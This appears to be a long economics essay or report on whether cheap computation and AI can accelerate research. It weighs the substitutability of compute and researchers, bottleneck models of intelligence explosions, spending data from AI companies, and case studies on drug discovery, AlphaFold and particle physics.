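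Jones calls the combination a double bottleneck. Slow tasks hold back progress within each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy. If better research raised productivity growth from 2 to 20 percent a year in industries that make up a tenth of spending, while everything else continued at 2 percent, growth in the whole economy would rise to 3.8 percent. It would then fall back as those industries' products got cheaper and people spent a smaller share of their income on them.

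This weakens one version of the argument from cheap computation. National income would have grown steadily whether computers had done little for research or had transformed it in a few fields whose products then became a small part of the economy. Complementarity between goods could therefore produce steady growth without any complementarity between research tasks. Measuring progress within a single field avoids this problem.

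Growth can continue, rather than fade as it does in Baumol's model, if machines keep taking over new tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), a draft of the model at the root of the dispute over explosive growth, analyzes this case. Machines' share of spending rises when they do more tasks, but it falls when they get cheaper or more plentiful, because σ is below 1 and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and machines' share of income levels off at about a third, even though the fraction of tasks they do approaches 100 percent. Aghion and colleagues say they have no strong view about which effect should be larger. That depends on the speed of automation, which their basic model takes as given.

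### Working backwards from the record

The reasoning so far starts with σ and derives a prediction. The argument from cheap computation instead infers a low σ from the absence of acceleration. That inference works only if a higher σ would have produced a visible acceleration.

The earlier example, in which computing has a 5 percent weight, extends to larger shares and lower values of σ. The figures are invented and don't come from Jones. They are based on a 100-million-fold fall in the price of computing over fifty years, with computers doing the same tasks throughout. At σ = 1, research input rises by a factor of 100 million raised to the power of computing's share.

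| Computing's share of research spending at the start | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 6.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| One third | 464 times | 7.1 times | 2.25 times |

If computing was a twentieth of research (top row), the two extremes differ by less than 2 percent a year, too little to show up in the productivity statistics. If it was a third (bottom row), σ = 1 would have raised research input by 13 percent a year for half a century, which would be hard to miss. The flat productivity record is therefore strong evidence against σ = 1 in the second case, but hardly any evidence in the first.

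The inference fails even if prices fell much further. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones said that calculations per dollar had grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, far more than Nordhaus's price series suggests. With a gain that large, a 5 percent share and σ = 1 give only a sevenfold rise in research input, and with σ = 0.5 research input still rises only by a factor of 1.1.

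In the same talk, Jones argued for strong bottlenecks with the example of a rocket that has a thousand parts but no engine, which won't fly however good the other parts are. The example rules out σ above 1, but it is consistent with both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, because a geometric average is also zero when any part of it is zero. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, so once the rocket had any engine, improving the other 999 parts would help without limit. A system that fails when one input is missing may therefore keep improving as the others become more abundant.

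Spending patterns are another clue to how well inputs substitute for each other. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, treats the decisive question for growth as how well information and everything else substitute for each other. If they are good substitutes, spending should shift towards the input that is getting cheaper. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, describes a simulation with σ = 1.25 in which capital improves by 10 percent a year. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never changes. At σ = 1, the share would stay constant. In the example with σ = 0.5, computing's share of research spending would fall from 5 percent to about 0.0005 percent.

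So a laboratory that still spends 5 percent of its budget on computing after such a fall in prices can't have both σ = 0.5 and an unchanged list of computer tasks. Either σ is close to 1, or computers kept taking on new tasks, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. The gain may be the same in both cases. Jones proves that a small improvement in machines, say 1 percent, speeds up progress by 1 percent times the machines' current share of spending. If laboratories switch each task to computers as soon as computers become slightly cheaper than people, the switch itself brings no jump, and the total gain comes only from these small improvements. A share that stays at 5 percent then gives a 2.5-fold rise whatever σ is. The gain is larger if computers take over a task only after they have become far cheaper than people, for instance because nobody had written the software earlier.

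The date at which one measures calculation's share of research spending also matters. When σ is low, that share shrinks as calculation gets cheaper, so a small computing budget in 2026 doesn't prove that calculation was always a small part of research. The starting share would include the wages of people doing sums, which made up much of what laboratories once spent on calculation.

### Ideas that get harder to find

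The other explanation for the missing acceleration is the value of φ. If φ is 0, a fixed research input adds the same absolute amount to the outcome every year. If φ is negative, it adds less each year, and if φ is positive, it adds more. But economists usually look at percentage growth, and a fixed research input keeps that constant only if φ is 1. If φ is lower, research input has to keep rising to maintain the same growth rate. DeLong's complaint about Moore's Law was in effect that people were treating φ = 1 as normal.

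If an outcome grows at a steady percentage rate, research input must rise by a factor of 2^(1−φ) each time the outcome doubles. Bloom and colleagues found that, for the whole economy, each 1 percent of improvement lowers research productivity by about 3 percent. This corresponds to a φ of about −2, so each doubling requires about eight times the research input. Their measure of input leaves out any extra help from faster computers, so the true φ must be even lower.

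How much lower φ must be again depends on computing's share of research. Suppose σ = 1, so there is no ceiling. If computers made research input 2.5 times larger than the spending figures suggest, a doubling took 20 times the input instead of 8 times, and φ is about −3.3, a modest correction to a rough estimate. If computers made it 464 times larger, φ has to be about −11, and each 1 percent of improvement makes the next about 12 percent harder instead of 3 percent. Without complementarity, harder ideas can easily explain the record only if computing was a small part of research.

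A low φ and a low σ can produce identical historical records but different forecasts. With φ at −2 and no bottleneck, a sudden tenfold increase in research input immediately raises the growth rate tenfold. The burst then fades as the remaining problems get harder, and if nothing else changes, growth returns to its old rate once the outcome has slightly more than doubled. With σ at 0.5 and machines confined to their current tasks, even infinitely good machines never produce a burst of that size. Jones expects both effects, with AI speeding up progress more at first than in the long run. The history of computing contains no such burst to look for, because prices fell gradually over decades and a tenfold gain never arrived all at once.

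### Better machines and wider automation

We also can't infer much about AI from a flat record if AI increases the share of research tasks that machines do, rather than their advantage at the tasks they already do. Suppose that computers do half of all research tasks and are 100 million times as cost-effective as people at them. With σ at 0.5, research is four times as productive as it would be without computers, and improving the computers further adds practically nothing. But if machines with the same advantage took over the other half, research productivity would be multiplied by another 25 million.

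We shouldn't expect that number, because a machine that can form hypotheses is unlikely to be 100 million times cheaper at it than a scientist. In a more sober example from Jones, machines do half of the tasks for a third of the spending, which with σ at 0.5 makes them four times as cost-effective as people. If machines no better than this take over the remaining tasks, progress speeds up 2.25 times. If the machines that take over those tasks are only just worth using, automating them brings no gain. Speeding up research enormously requires both wide automation and machines that are much more cost-effective than people.

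In 2026, Tadepalli restated the distinction for AI research as one between efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, which is the automation share. Many earlier models of an intelligence explosion merged the two into a single quantity of research labour, so that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

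If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable, but Tadepalli calls it more efficient because it is doing the same task. AI with better research judgement than any human would also count only as more efficient.

If the human workforce stays fixed, Tadepalli's ceiling on research is

(1 − automation share)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people would achieve without AI. It has the same form as Jones's ceiling, but with the share of tasks in place of the share of spending. At Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most a sixfold gain, and automating 90 percent allows about 370-fold. Efficiency moves research towards the ceiling and capability raises it. With efficiency alone, research gets stuck just below the ceiling, as in Baumol's model. Capability alone fails for a less obvious reason. The number of chips is fixed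 in the model, so when AI can do more tasks, the same computing power has to cover all of them, and each one gets less.

For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to at least double both efficiency and the ceiling. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 of the ceiling, with wide uncertainty around both. Efficiency has the lower value in 80 percent of the simulations. The opposite happened with computers, which became cheaper very quickly while researchers kept much of the work. In Tadepalli's terms, the past fifty years combined rapid efficiency gains with slow capability gains, and the model would have predicted little acceleration from that.

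σ matters little here. Learning its exact value would remove only about 2 percent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45 percent for the rate of efficiency progress. Even with σ at 0, where no task can make up for any other, Tadepalli's main figures still give about 1.35 doublings of the ceiling, which is enough for an explosion. But this result depends on how fast AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli infers this speed from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that the human share of the work will keep shrinking in step as those tasks get longer. If some short but essential tasks prove hard to automate, the human share stops shrinking, the ceiling stops rising, and σ becomes decisive again.

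## Estimates from spending, research teams and AI laboratories

Spending on computers should reflect how easily they replace other inputs. If computers become ten times cheaper relative to other inputs and σ is 0.5, firms use only about three times as much computing relative to those inputs, so relative spending on computing falls by about two-thirds. Relative spending would stay the same at σ = 1 and grow at higher values, as long as computers kept doing the same tasks.

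### What the economy pays for computers

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to private business in the United States. The share of income that went to computers, rather than to workers, buildings or other machines, rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers spread almost everywhere in those years, but "rapid price declines dominate", as Jones writes in his slides. The share should fall in this way if σ is below 1, and Jones and Tonetti think the decline may be very informative about the effects of AI.

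The share fell, as it should if σ is below 1, but it fell too little to suggest a very low σ. Suppose computers got 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other inputs between 2000 and 2024, which would be slow by historical standards. By 2024 they would have been about 12 times cheaper. If they did the same tasks throughout, a fall in the share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.85. With σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, the share would have fallen below 0.8 percent. If prices fell faster, the implied σ is closer to 1.

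The low value can still be right if computers kept taking on new tasks, which would raise their share and offset most of the decline. New tasks would also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s, when computers were getting cheaper very quickly. The same data therefore fit both a σ of 0.85 with no new tasks and a σ of 0.3 with many.

Jones and Tonetti therefore rely mostly on other evidence for σ = 0.3. Gechert and co-authors surveyed published estimates for labour and capital and favour an average of 0.3, while more recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms can automate some tasks, so labour and capital replace each other more easily than tasks do. That makes these estimates an upper limit on σ between tasks.

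None of them comes from research. The model assumes that society produces new ideas from the same goods and services it uses for everything else, so research has the same σ as the rest of the economy.

### Freezing the tasks of 1950

The main historical result in the paper concerns what would have happened if machines had improved but never taken over another task. Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into two parts:

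productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from anything that raises output generally. In private business, total factor productivity has grown by 1.2 percent a year since 1950, and about 35 percent of income has gone to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, which accounts for all of the growth and leaves a baseline of about zero. They find this plausible because a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950 was.

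They then keep the set of automated tasks fixed from 1950 but let machines improve at the same rate as before. Because σ is low, machines' share of income shrinks as machines improve. By 2023 that share is practically zero instead of 42 percent, so further improvement adds almost nothing. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth since 1950 disappears. Fixing the set in 1987 instead removes at least half of later growth in the software industry, and a fifth in computer manufacturing, where productivity also grew quickly for other reasons.

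If this is right, cheaper computation mattered for growth mainly because machines kept taking over more tasks. But the exercise isn't evidence for a low σ, because the value of σ is assumed. It also requires an estimate of how fast machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti get from what they call a "heroic measurement". They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated at different dates. According to ChatGPT, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

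The results are very sensitive to those judgements. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves almost no case for machines as the source of growth. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Changing σ matters less, but oddly, the freeze removes more growth when σ is higher. It removes 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. This happens because automation in the model makes workers more productive by concentrating them on fewer tasks, and the effect grows with σ. At σ = 0.5, automation at ChatGPT's rate should have raised labour productivity by more than it actually rose, so something else must have been getting worse by about 0.9 percent a year. That seems unlikely over such a long period,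 so either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation.

### Slow and fast futures

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to forecast the effects of AI. In a preliminary exercise, they assume that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks worth a third of national income and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by only 18 percent if σ is 0.3, but by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and it more than triples if σ is 0.75.

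In their full simulations, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. In the slow version, AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth. In the fast version, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. These figures are preliminary and differ between versions of the paper, which is why the fastest scenario mentioned earlier reached 13 percent growth by 2040.

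Weak links mostly delay the explosion in these simulations. Even in the slow version, growth approaches 19 percent a year if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking towards zero, but this takes an extremely long time. For the first 75 years, the results look the same whether 3 percent of tasks can never be automated or all of them eventually can.

In the model, an approximate test for explosive growth is whether the rate at which people improve, plus the automation rate divided by (1−σ), is greater than the growth rate of output. In the slow version, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows by 3 percent. The ratio of the first total to output growth is just under 1 when σ is 0.3, but 1.3 when only σ is changed, to 0.5. The slow version therefore avoids an explosion partly because it uses a value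 of σ that comes from factories and national accounts. Growth would explode with another value well within the range of published estimates.

Coey objects to the structure of the model as well as its numbers. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would direct their research to whichever tasks were holding them back. It has no separate category for ideas about AI, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves other machines, such as tractors. It takes the difficulty of research from past data, although AI might make research easier by retrieving and recombining earlier work, or by choosing better questions. Coey also suggests adding digital workers that companies could build like any other capital.

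Adding digital workers would change little if they could only do what machines already do. They would matter if they could do any task a person can, but that assumes a higher automation share, not a different σ. The argument about aiming research at bottlenecks is harder to assess. Growth did not speed up during the computer age even though companies had strong reasons to attack their bottlenecks, but they may have lacked the tools. Other critics accept a low σ but dispute how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about AI that can learn many kinds of work.

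### Scientists as weak links

In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) scored each scientist and inventor by citation impact, taking their co-authors into account, and studied how the scores of a team's members combine. The weaker members predicted a team's impact better than the stronger ones. In a typical field, the team's impact was close to the harmonic average of its members' scores, which corresponds to σ = 0.5.

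If two authors have scores of 10 and 90, their arithmetic average is 50, their geometric average is 30 and their harmonic average is 18. Raising the weaker author's score to 90 would lift the harmonic average to 90, while raising the stronger author's score, however far, would lift it no higher than 20.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019) compares the finding to the O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The comparison understates the result, because the O-ring model multiplies workers' qualities together, as happens when σ is 1, and a harmonic average penalizes weakness more than multiplication does.

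According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes, the scores also worked outside the sample, predicting the impact of new papers and patents, and election to the US National Academy of Sciences, better than existing measures did. Scientists with similar citation impact tend to work together, so they seem to behave as though the pattern were real. That sorting also makes the estimate harder to interpret, because teams that mix strong and weak members are unusual and may form for reasons that affect citations, as when a famous scientist lends a name to a student's minor project.

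The results for co-authors are better evidence of bottlenecks in research than the national accounts are, because they measure research rather than the production of goods. They are weaker evidence about computers, which have no citation scores, and the differences between scientists are tiny compared with the 100-million-fold fall in the price of computation. Co-authors also do overlapping work. A strong scientist can redo a weak colleague's statistics, but a fast computer can't fix a badly chosen hypothesis, so σ between people and computers could well be lower than σ between co-authors. However, a laboratory can change its methods over decades in response to cheap computing, while co-authors have only the team they started with, which suggests that σ between people and computers could be higher.

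The finding applies more naturally to AI systems that work as researchers. If an infinitely good AI replaced the weaker author in the example, the harmonic average would rise from 18 to 180, a much bigger gain than from replacing the stronger one. It could go no higher because the remaining human would still limit the team. The team's impact could rise as far as the AI's ability did only if AI replaced both authors. With the same σ of 0.5, the gain can therefore be tiny, tenfold or unlimited, depending on whom AI replaces.

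### Two answers from the same AI companies

The closest anyone has come to measuring σ between compute and researchers is a study of AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. They asked how much more research compute per employee the companies used as compute got cheaper relative to wages. If a company minimises its costs, then

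ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

and σ is the slope of a line through the data. The slope came out at 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like very good substitutes. Each time compute got 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, the companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee.

AI models also got much bigger in those years, and results from experiments on small models may be useless for large ones. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with a company's largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments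 would contribute nothing.

A hypothetical example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, training runs and research compute both grow 500-fold, and the company hires a quarter more staff.

| | Counting compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price relative to wages | 10 times cheaper | 50 times dearer |
| Change in quantity per employee | 400 times more | 20 percent less |
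| Implied σ | 2.6 | 0.06 |

In the left-hand column, the input became cheaper and the company bought much more of it, as it would with a good substitute. In the right-hand column, each experiment needs 500 times as much compute, so it costs 50 times as much even though compute is cheaper. The company still runs nearly as many experiments per employee, as it would if they were essential.

Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. That favours the second version, but its data are worse. They had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they applied the ratio from a report on OpenAI, which spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so differences in experiments per employee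 can come only from headcount, which includes sales and office staff. The estimate near zero therefore mostly reflects how AI companies hired.

The first estimate of σ is probably too high, because the regression attributes AI companies' enormous increase in compute to falling prices. The companies increased their compute because they discovered that bigger models worked better and because investors gave them the money. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that companies' decisions to scale up training explain much of the variation in the data.

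Whitfill and Wu calculate that if σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, an explosion is possible only if φ, which describes how progress affects later progress, is above 1. But if φ were above 1, progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI help, which they find implausible.

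### How many experiments do researchers need?

The argument over near-frontier experiments grew out of Tom Davidson's essay on compute bottlenecks for Forethought. Published estimates of σ for labour and capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI software progress to between 2 and 100 times its current speed, however many AI researchers there were. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research and settles on a range of 0.83 to 1.

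Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of many thousands, so their estimates may not apply. Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because people need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI systems to invent such methods in days or weeks. Most existing estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of the median one. The median guess was six times faster. With σ at 0.71 and equal weights on labour and capital, progress could not get much faster than that even with unlimited superhuman researchers.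 If the guess is roughly right, σ must be higher than 0.71, although a survey of eight people is weak evidence.

A critic of the essay made a more damaging argument against a low σ. Since 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the current boom, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold, while the number of researchers has grown perhaps a thousandfold. If σ were low, such a lopsided change should mean that either compute was so scarce in 2012 that extra researchers would have been nearly useless, or researchers are so scarce now that extra compute is nearly useless. Neither seems true, since AI companies pay enormous salaries and their researchers keep asking for more compute.

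Spending estimates support the critic. If compute and researchers mattered equally in 2012 and σ is 0.71, compute should now account for about 1 percent of research spending. Rough estimates for leading AI companies put its share at 59 to 75 percent.

Another participant objected that relative prices had changed too. Companies will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, even if the two are complements, so growth in quantities doesn't show that σ is high. This is correct, and it is why Whitfill and Wu compared quantities with prices. But it doesn't justify a low σ for raw compute, because when σ is below 1, the quantity rises by a smaller proportion than the price falls, and compute's share of spending should still have fallen.

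Davidson accepted the argument against a low σ for raw compute, but thought it was much weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has hardly grown, and may have shrunk, because training runs grew at least as fast as the compute available for experiments. Davidson guessed that the effective supply of researchers had grown only about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and less able new hires. If experiments and researchers started out equally important and σ is 0.71, experiments should now take about 72 percent of spending. That is close to the actual share at companies, although the equal starting point is only an assumption.

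So σ could still be low, but only if researchers need experiments near the frontier. Forethought's essay had already argued that they don't. The number of near-frontier experiments that researchers worldwide could afford fell considerably over ten years, which should have slowed progress in algorithms if those experiments were a serious bottleneck, but progress apparently didn't slow. Each leading company may have kept up its own number of experiments by spending more, so that the decline happened elsewhere. Growth in the number of researchers could also have sustained progress, but not if σ was near zero.

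The history of particular discoveries is also mixed. Researchers first demonstrated the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in training runs that one modern chip could finish in about an hour. Today's largest runs are roughly ten million times larger. This suggests that small experiments can be enough to find an important idea. However, some of the biggest improvements help large models far more than small ones, so researchers who ran only small experiments might underrate or miss them.

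This affects the ceiling as well as σ. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress then increases the supply of both experiments and AI researchers, so even a low σ does not necessarily stop an explosion. But if every experiment has to keep up with the best models, the gain cancels out, because the best models use the better algorithms too.

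The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's computers whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would presumably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if making OpenAI's researchers ten times faster didn't help, since nothing is special about the speed at which humans think. Davidson considered this probably the best argument against a low σ for near-frontier experiments, but not a decisive one. The slow company might have more compute than its staff could use, whereas real researchers say they are short of it, which is some evidence that today's companies are already near the point where experiments start to limit them. That evidence shows that more compute would help, but it doesn't rule out that more or better researchers would help too.

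### Falling shares and rising budgets

Researchers in both debates infer σ from spending. In the economy as a whole, computers got cheaper and their share of income fell, so Jones and Tonetti conclude that σ is below 1. At AI companies, compute got cheaper and its share of spending rose. By the same reasoning, σ should be above 1 there, and Whitfill and Wu found that it was when they counted raw compute.

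Both estimates could be right, since AI companies and the whole economy use computers for different things. A firm that mostly needs payroll software has little use for a thousand times more computation, while an AI company can always train a larger model. But if AI companies' budgets are rising because experiments are getting more expensive, σ could be below 1 both for them and for the whole economy. We can't infer anything about σ from spending without knowing what people were buying.

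This is also a problem for the argument from cheap computation, which counts operations. Operations became many millions of times cheaper. But if scientists need state-of-the-art simulations or analyses, which get bigger every time computers do, the price of what they need fell much less. A laboratory could have spent the same share of its budget on computing for decades and got about the same number of state-of-the-art calculations each year. In that case no research input became millions of times more abundant, and the absence of a millionfold acceleration is little evidence about σ. The larger calculations may well have been better, but the price of an operation doesn't measure how much better.

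### Experiments that could measure σ

Spending data from a few companies probably can't settle the debate. Companies' own reports about AI speeding up their research don't help much either because, as Tadepalli notes, each company publishes different statistics. Some participants have proposed experiments instead. The most direct would give AI researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much progress they made.

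The budgets would have to differ a lot. Assuming compute and researchers normally matter equally, a team that kept all its staff would progress at these fractions of its usual speed:

| σ | Half the usual compute | One-hundredth of the usual compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 35% |
| 1 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.71 | 69% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2% |

Halving a team's compute budget would be almost uninformative, because no one can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 67 percent from 73 percent. Estimates based on twofold variation are unreliable for forecasting an intelligence explosion for the same reason. Cutting the budget to a hundredth would separate the possibilities fairly well. It would also resemble the situation people want to forecast, because the team would have a hundred times as many researchers per chip. If doubling both researchers and compute doubles progress,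 a team that still made 10 percent of its usual progress would imply that a hundredfold workforce with the usual compute would go ten times as fast, while 2 percent would imply only twice as fast.

The teams would need enough time to adapt. Researchers used to plentiful compute would do badly in their first month without it, so a short experiment would make σ look lower than it is. The teams would also have to work without copying ideas from better-equipped colleagues, which is difficult in a field that publishes so much.

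A second experiment would test whether near-frontier runs are necessary. Researchers could collect many algorithmic improvements found in small runs, try them at increasingly large scales, and check whether the best ones stayed the best. If they did, raw compute would be the right input to count, and the evidence for a σ near zero would be much weaker. If the rankings kept changing, Davidson's version would look much more plausible. The last steps of the test would need as much compute as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could run them.

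## Case studies of fields that gained cheap computation

Until someone runs such experiments, the most detailed evidence comes from individual fields, where you can see which tasks computers took over, what happened to the field's output, and what researchers were waiting for afterwards. None of these fields isolates the effect of cheap computation, because other tools improved at the same time.

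### Drug discovery

Finding a drug is a long process of filtering. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and screen large numbers of molecules for any that act on it. They test the promising ones in cells and animals, and the few that pass go on to tests in people.

The early steps of drug discovery became much faster and cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays takes at most a thousandth of the labour it took fifty years earlier. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, sequencing the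 first human genome took over ten years and $3 billion, while a later one took a few days and $1,000. Computers contributed to all these gains, but so did chemistry and robotics.

Meanwhile, drugs became far more expensive to discover. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and co-authors named this trend Eroom's Law ("Moore" backwards) in 2012. Approvals held steady at 20 to 30 a year while spending rose sharply. Bloom and colleagues found a much smaller, fivefold fall for 1970 to 2015, partly because they studied different years and partly because Scannell adjusts spending for prices instead of wages, which counts higher pay for scientists as more research.

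A bottleneck in clinical trials can't explain all of the hundredfold fall in productivity. If trials had only limited the pace, cheaper screening would have made no difference and productivity would have stayed flat, so something else must have got worse.

Scannell thinks the main cause is probably the success of earlier drugs. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper and works as well as ever, so a new drug for the same disease has to be better than a good, cheap one. About a third of American prescriptions were for generic drugs in 1994, and over 90 percent are now. Companies therefore moved to diseases where research had always gone badly, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Researchers also gave up some productive methods for good reasons, including experiments on patients in the 1950s and 1960s that would horrify people today.

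The diseases that still lack good treatments are also the ones for which laboratory tests are least informative. Animal models of bacterial infection predicted very well which antibiotics would work in people, but those antibiotics worked so well that companies had little reason to keep using the models. Animal models of many cancers predict poorly, but researchers still use them because they have nothing better.

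Scannell and Bosley modeled drug discovery by giving each candidate drug two scores, one for its performance in a laboratory test and one for how well it would work in patients. The correlation between the scores measures how well the test predicts a drug's performance in patients. They calculated that when successful drugs are rare, lowering this correlation by 0.1 can cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of candidates tested.

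A simplified version shows why. Suppose a company screens 1,000 candidates with a test whose correlation with results in patients is 0.5, then picks the one with the best score. If the correlation drops to 0.4, the company has to screen more than 20,000 candidates to find an equally good drug. Screening 100 times as many candidates with the same test improves the pick by only about a third. In this version the quality of the test multiplies the benefit of screening, so screening more candidates always helps, but the benefit grows extremely slowly.

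Better tests would therefore be very valuable, but companies have weak incentives to develop them. A company can patent a molecule, but if it develops a better disease model and proves in trials that a new mechanism works, competitors can use that knowledge for free. A bottleneck may therefore not attract funding even when everyone knows about it. By 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with models that almost everyone involved thought inadequate.

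The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals have roughly doubled since. Charles River Laboratories counts 46 in 2025, up from 20 in 2005. Scannell attributes much of the upturn to genetics, which helped researchers build good models of rare diseases caused by single genes. That fits the theory about tests, although each drug for a rare disease helps fewer patients.

Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Returns on research recovered to 7 percent, but would be 2.9 percent without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new weight-loss treatments. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the number of drugs in development quadrupled from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. So companies have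 become much better at producing candidates, but approvals have risen by less.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is probably the clearest example of AI almost solving one difficult task within a much longer process.

Benjamin Jones lists some of the other steps in designing a cancer drug. Researchers have to identify a mutation that drives the cancer, understand how the protein behaves after the cell has chemically modified it, and find a compound that disrupts the protein without serious side effects. Then they have to test the compound in cells, animals and people. Knowing a protein's shape helps them find a compound that binds to it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

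*Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of drug-testing methods, reports that about 10 percent of drugs entering clinical trials win approval and that failures account for about 75 percent of development costs. Raising the success rate to 20 percent would halve the number of drugs companies have to test in people for each approval. Free protein structures save companies only the money they used to spend on finding structures, unless the structures also lead to drugs that fail less often.

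AI may help drug programmes succeed more often, and the IQVIA Institute reported early evidence of this in 2026. Scannell expected only modest effects in the near term, because AI needs training data that resemble the real problem, and such data hardly exist for poorly understood diseases.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect experiments and clinical trials to hold back overall output for a long time, even though they consider AlphaFold a strong design aid. But their formal model multiplies the productivity of four stages (choosing questions, generating ideas, designing and testing). Taken literally, this means that a tenfold improvement in design makes science ten times as productive, even if testing doesn't improve at all. The history of drug discovery fits their warning about bottlenecks much better than their model.

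### Particle physics

Collider detectors produce far more data than people could read. Software reconstructs particle paths and picks out the rare collisions that might be interesting. Shears, in *How AI can help (and hopefully not hinder) physics*, recalls first noticing AI's potential in the early 2000s, while working on an experiment at Fermilab. Physics World's *AI and particle physics* traces the field's adoption of AI back three decades.

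Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses this field in a comment on Jones's paper. According to Jones's summary, computing radically improved some of the key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Hall also notes that new tools can create new work for people. A detector that records more collisions, for example, gives physicists more decisions about which ones to keep and more false signals to rule out.

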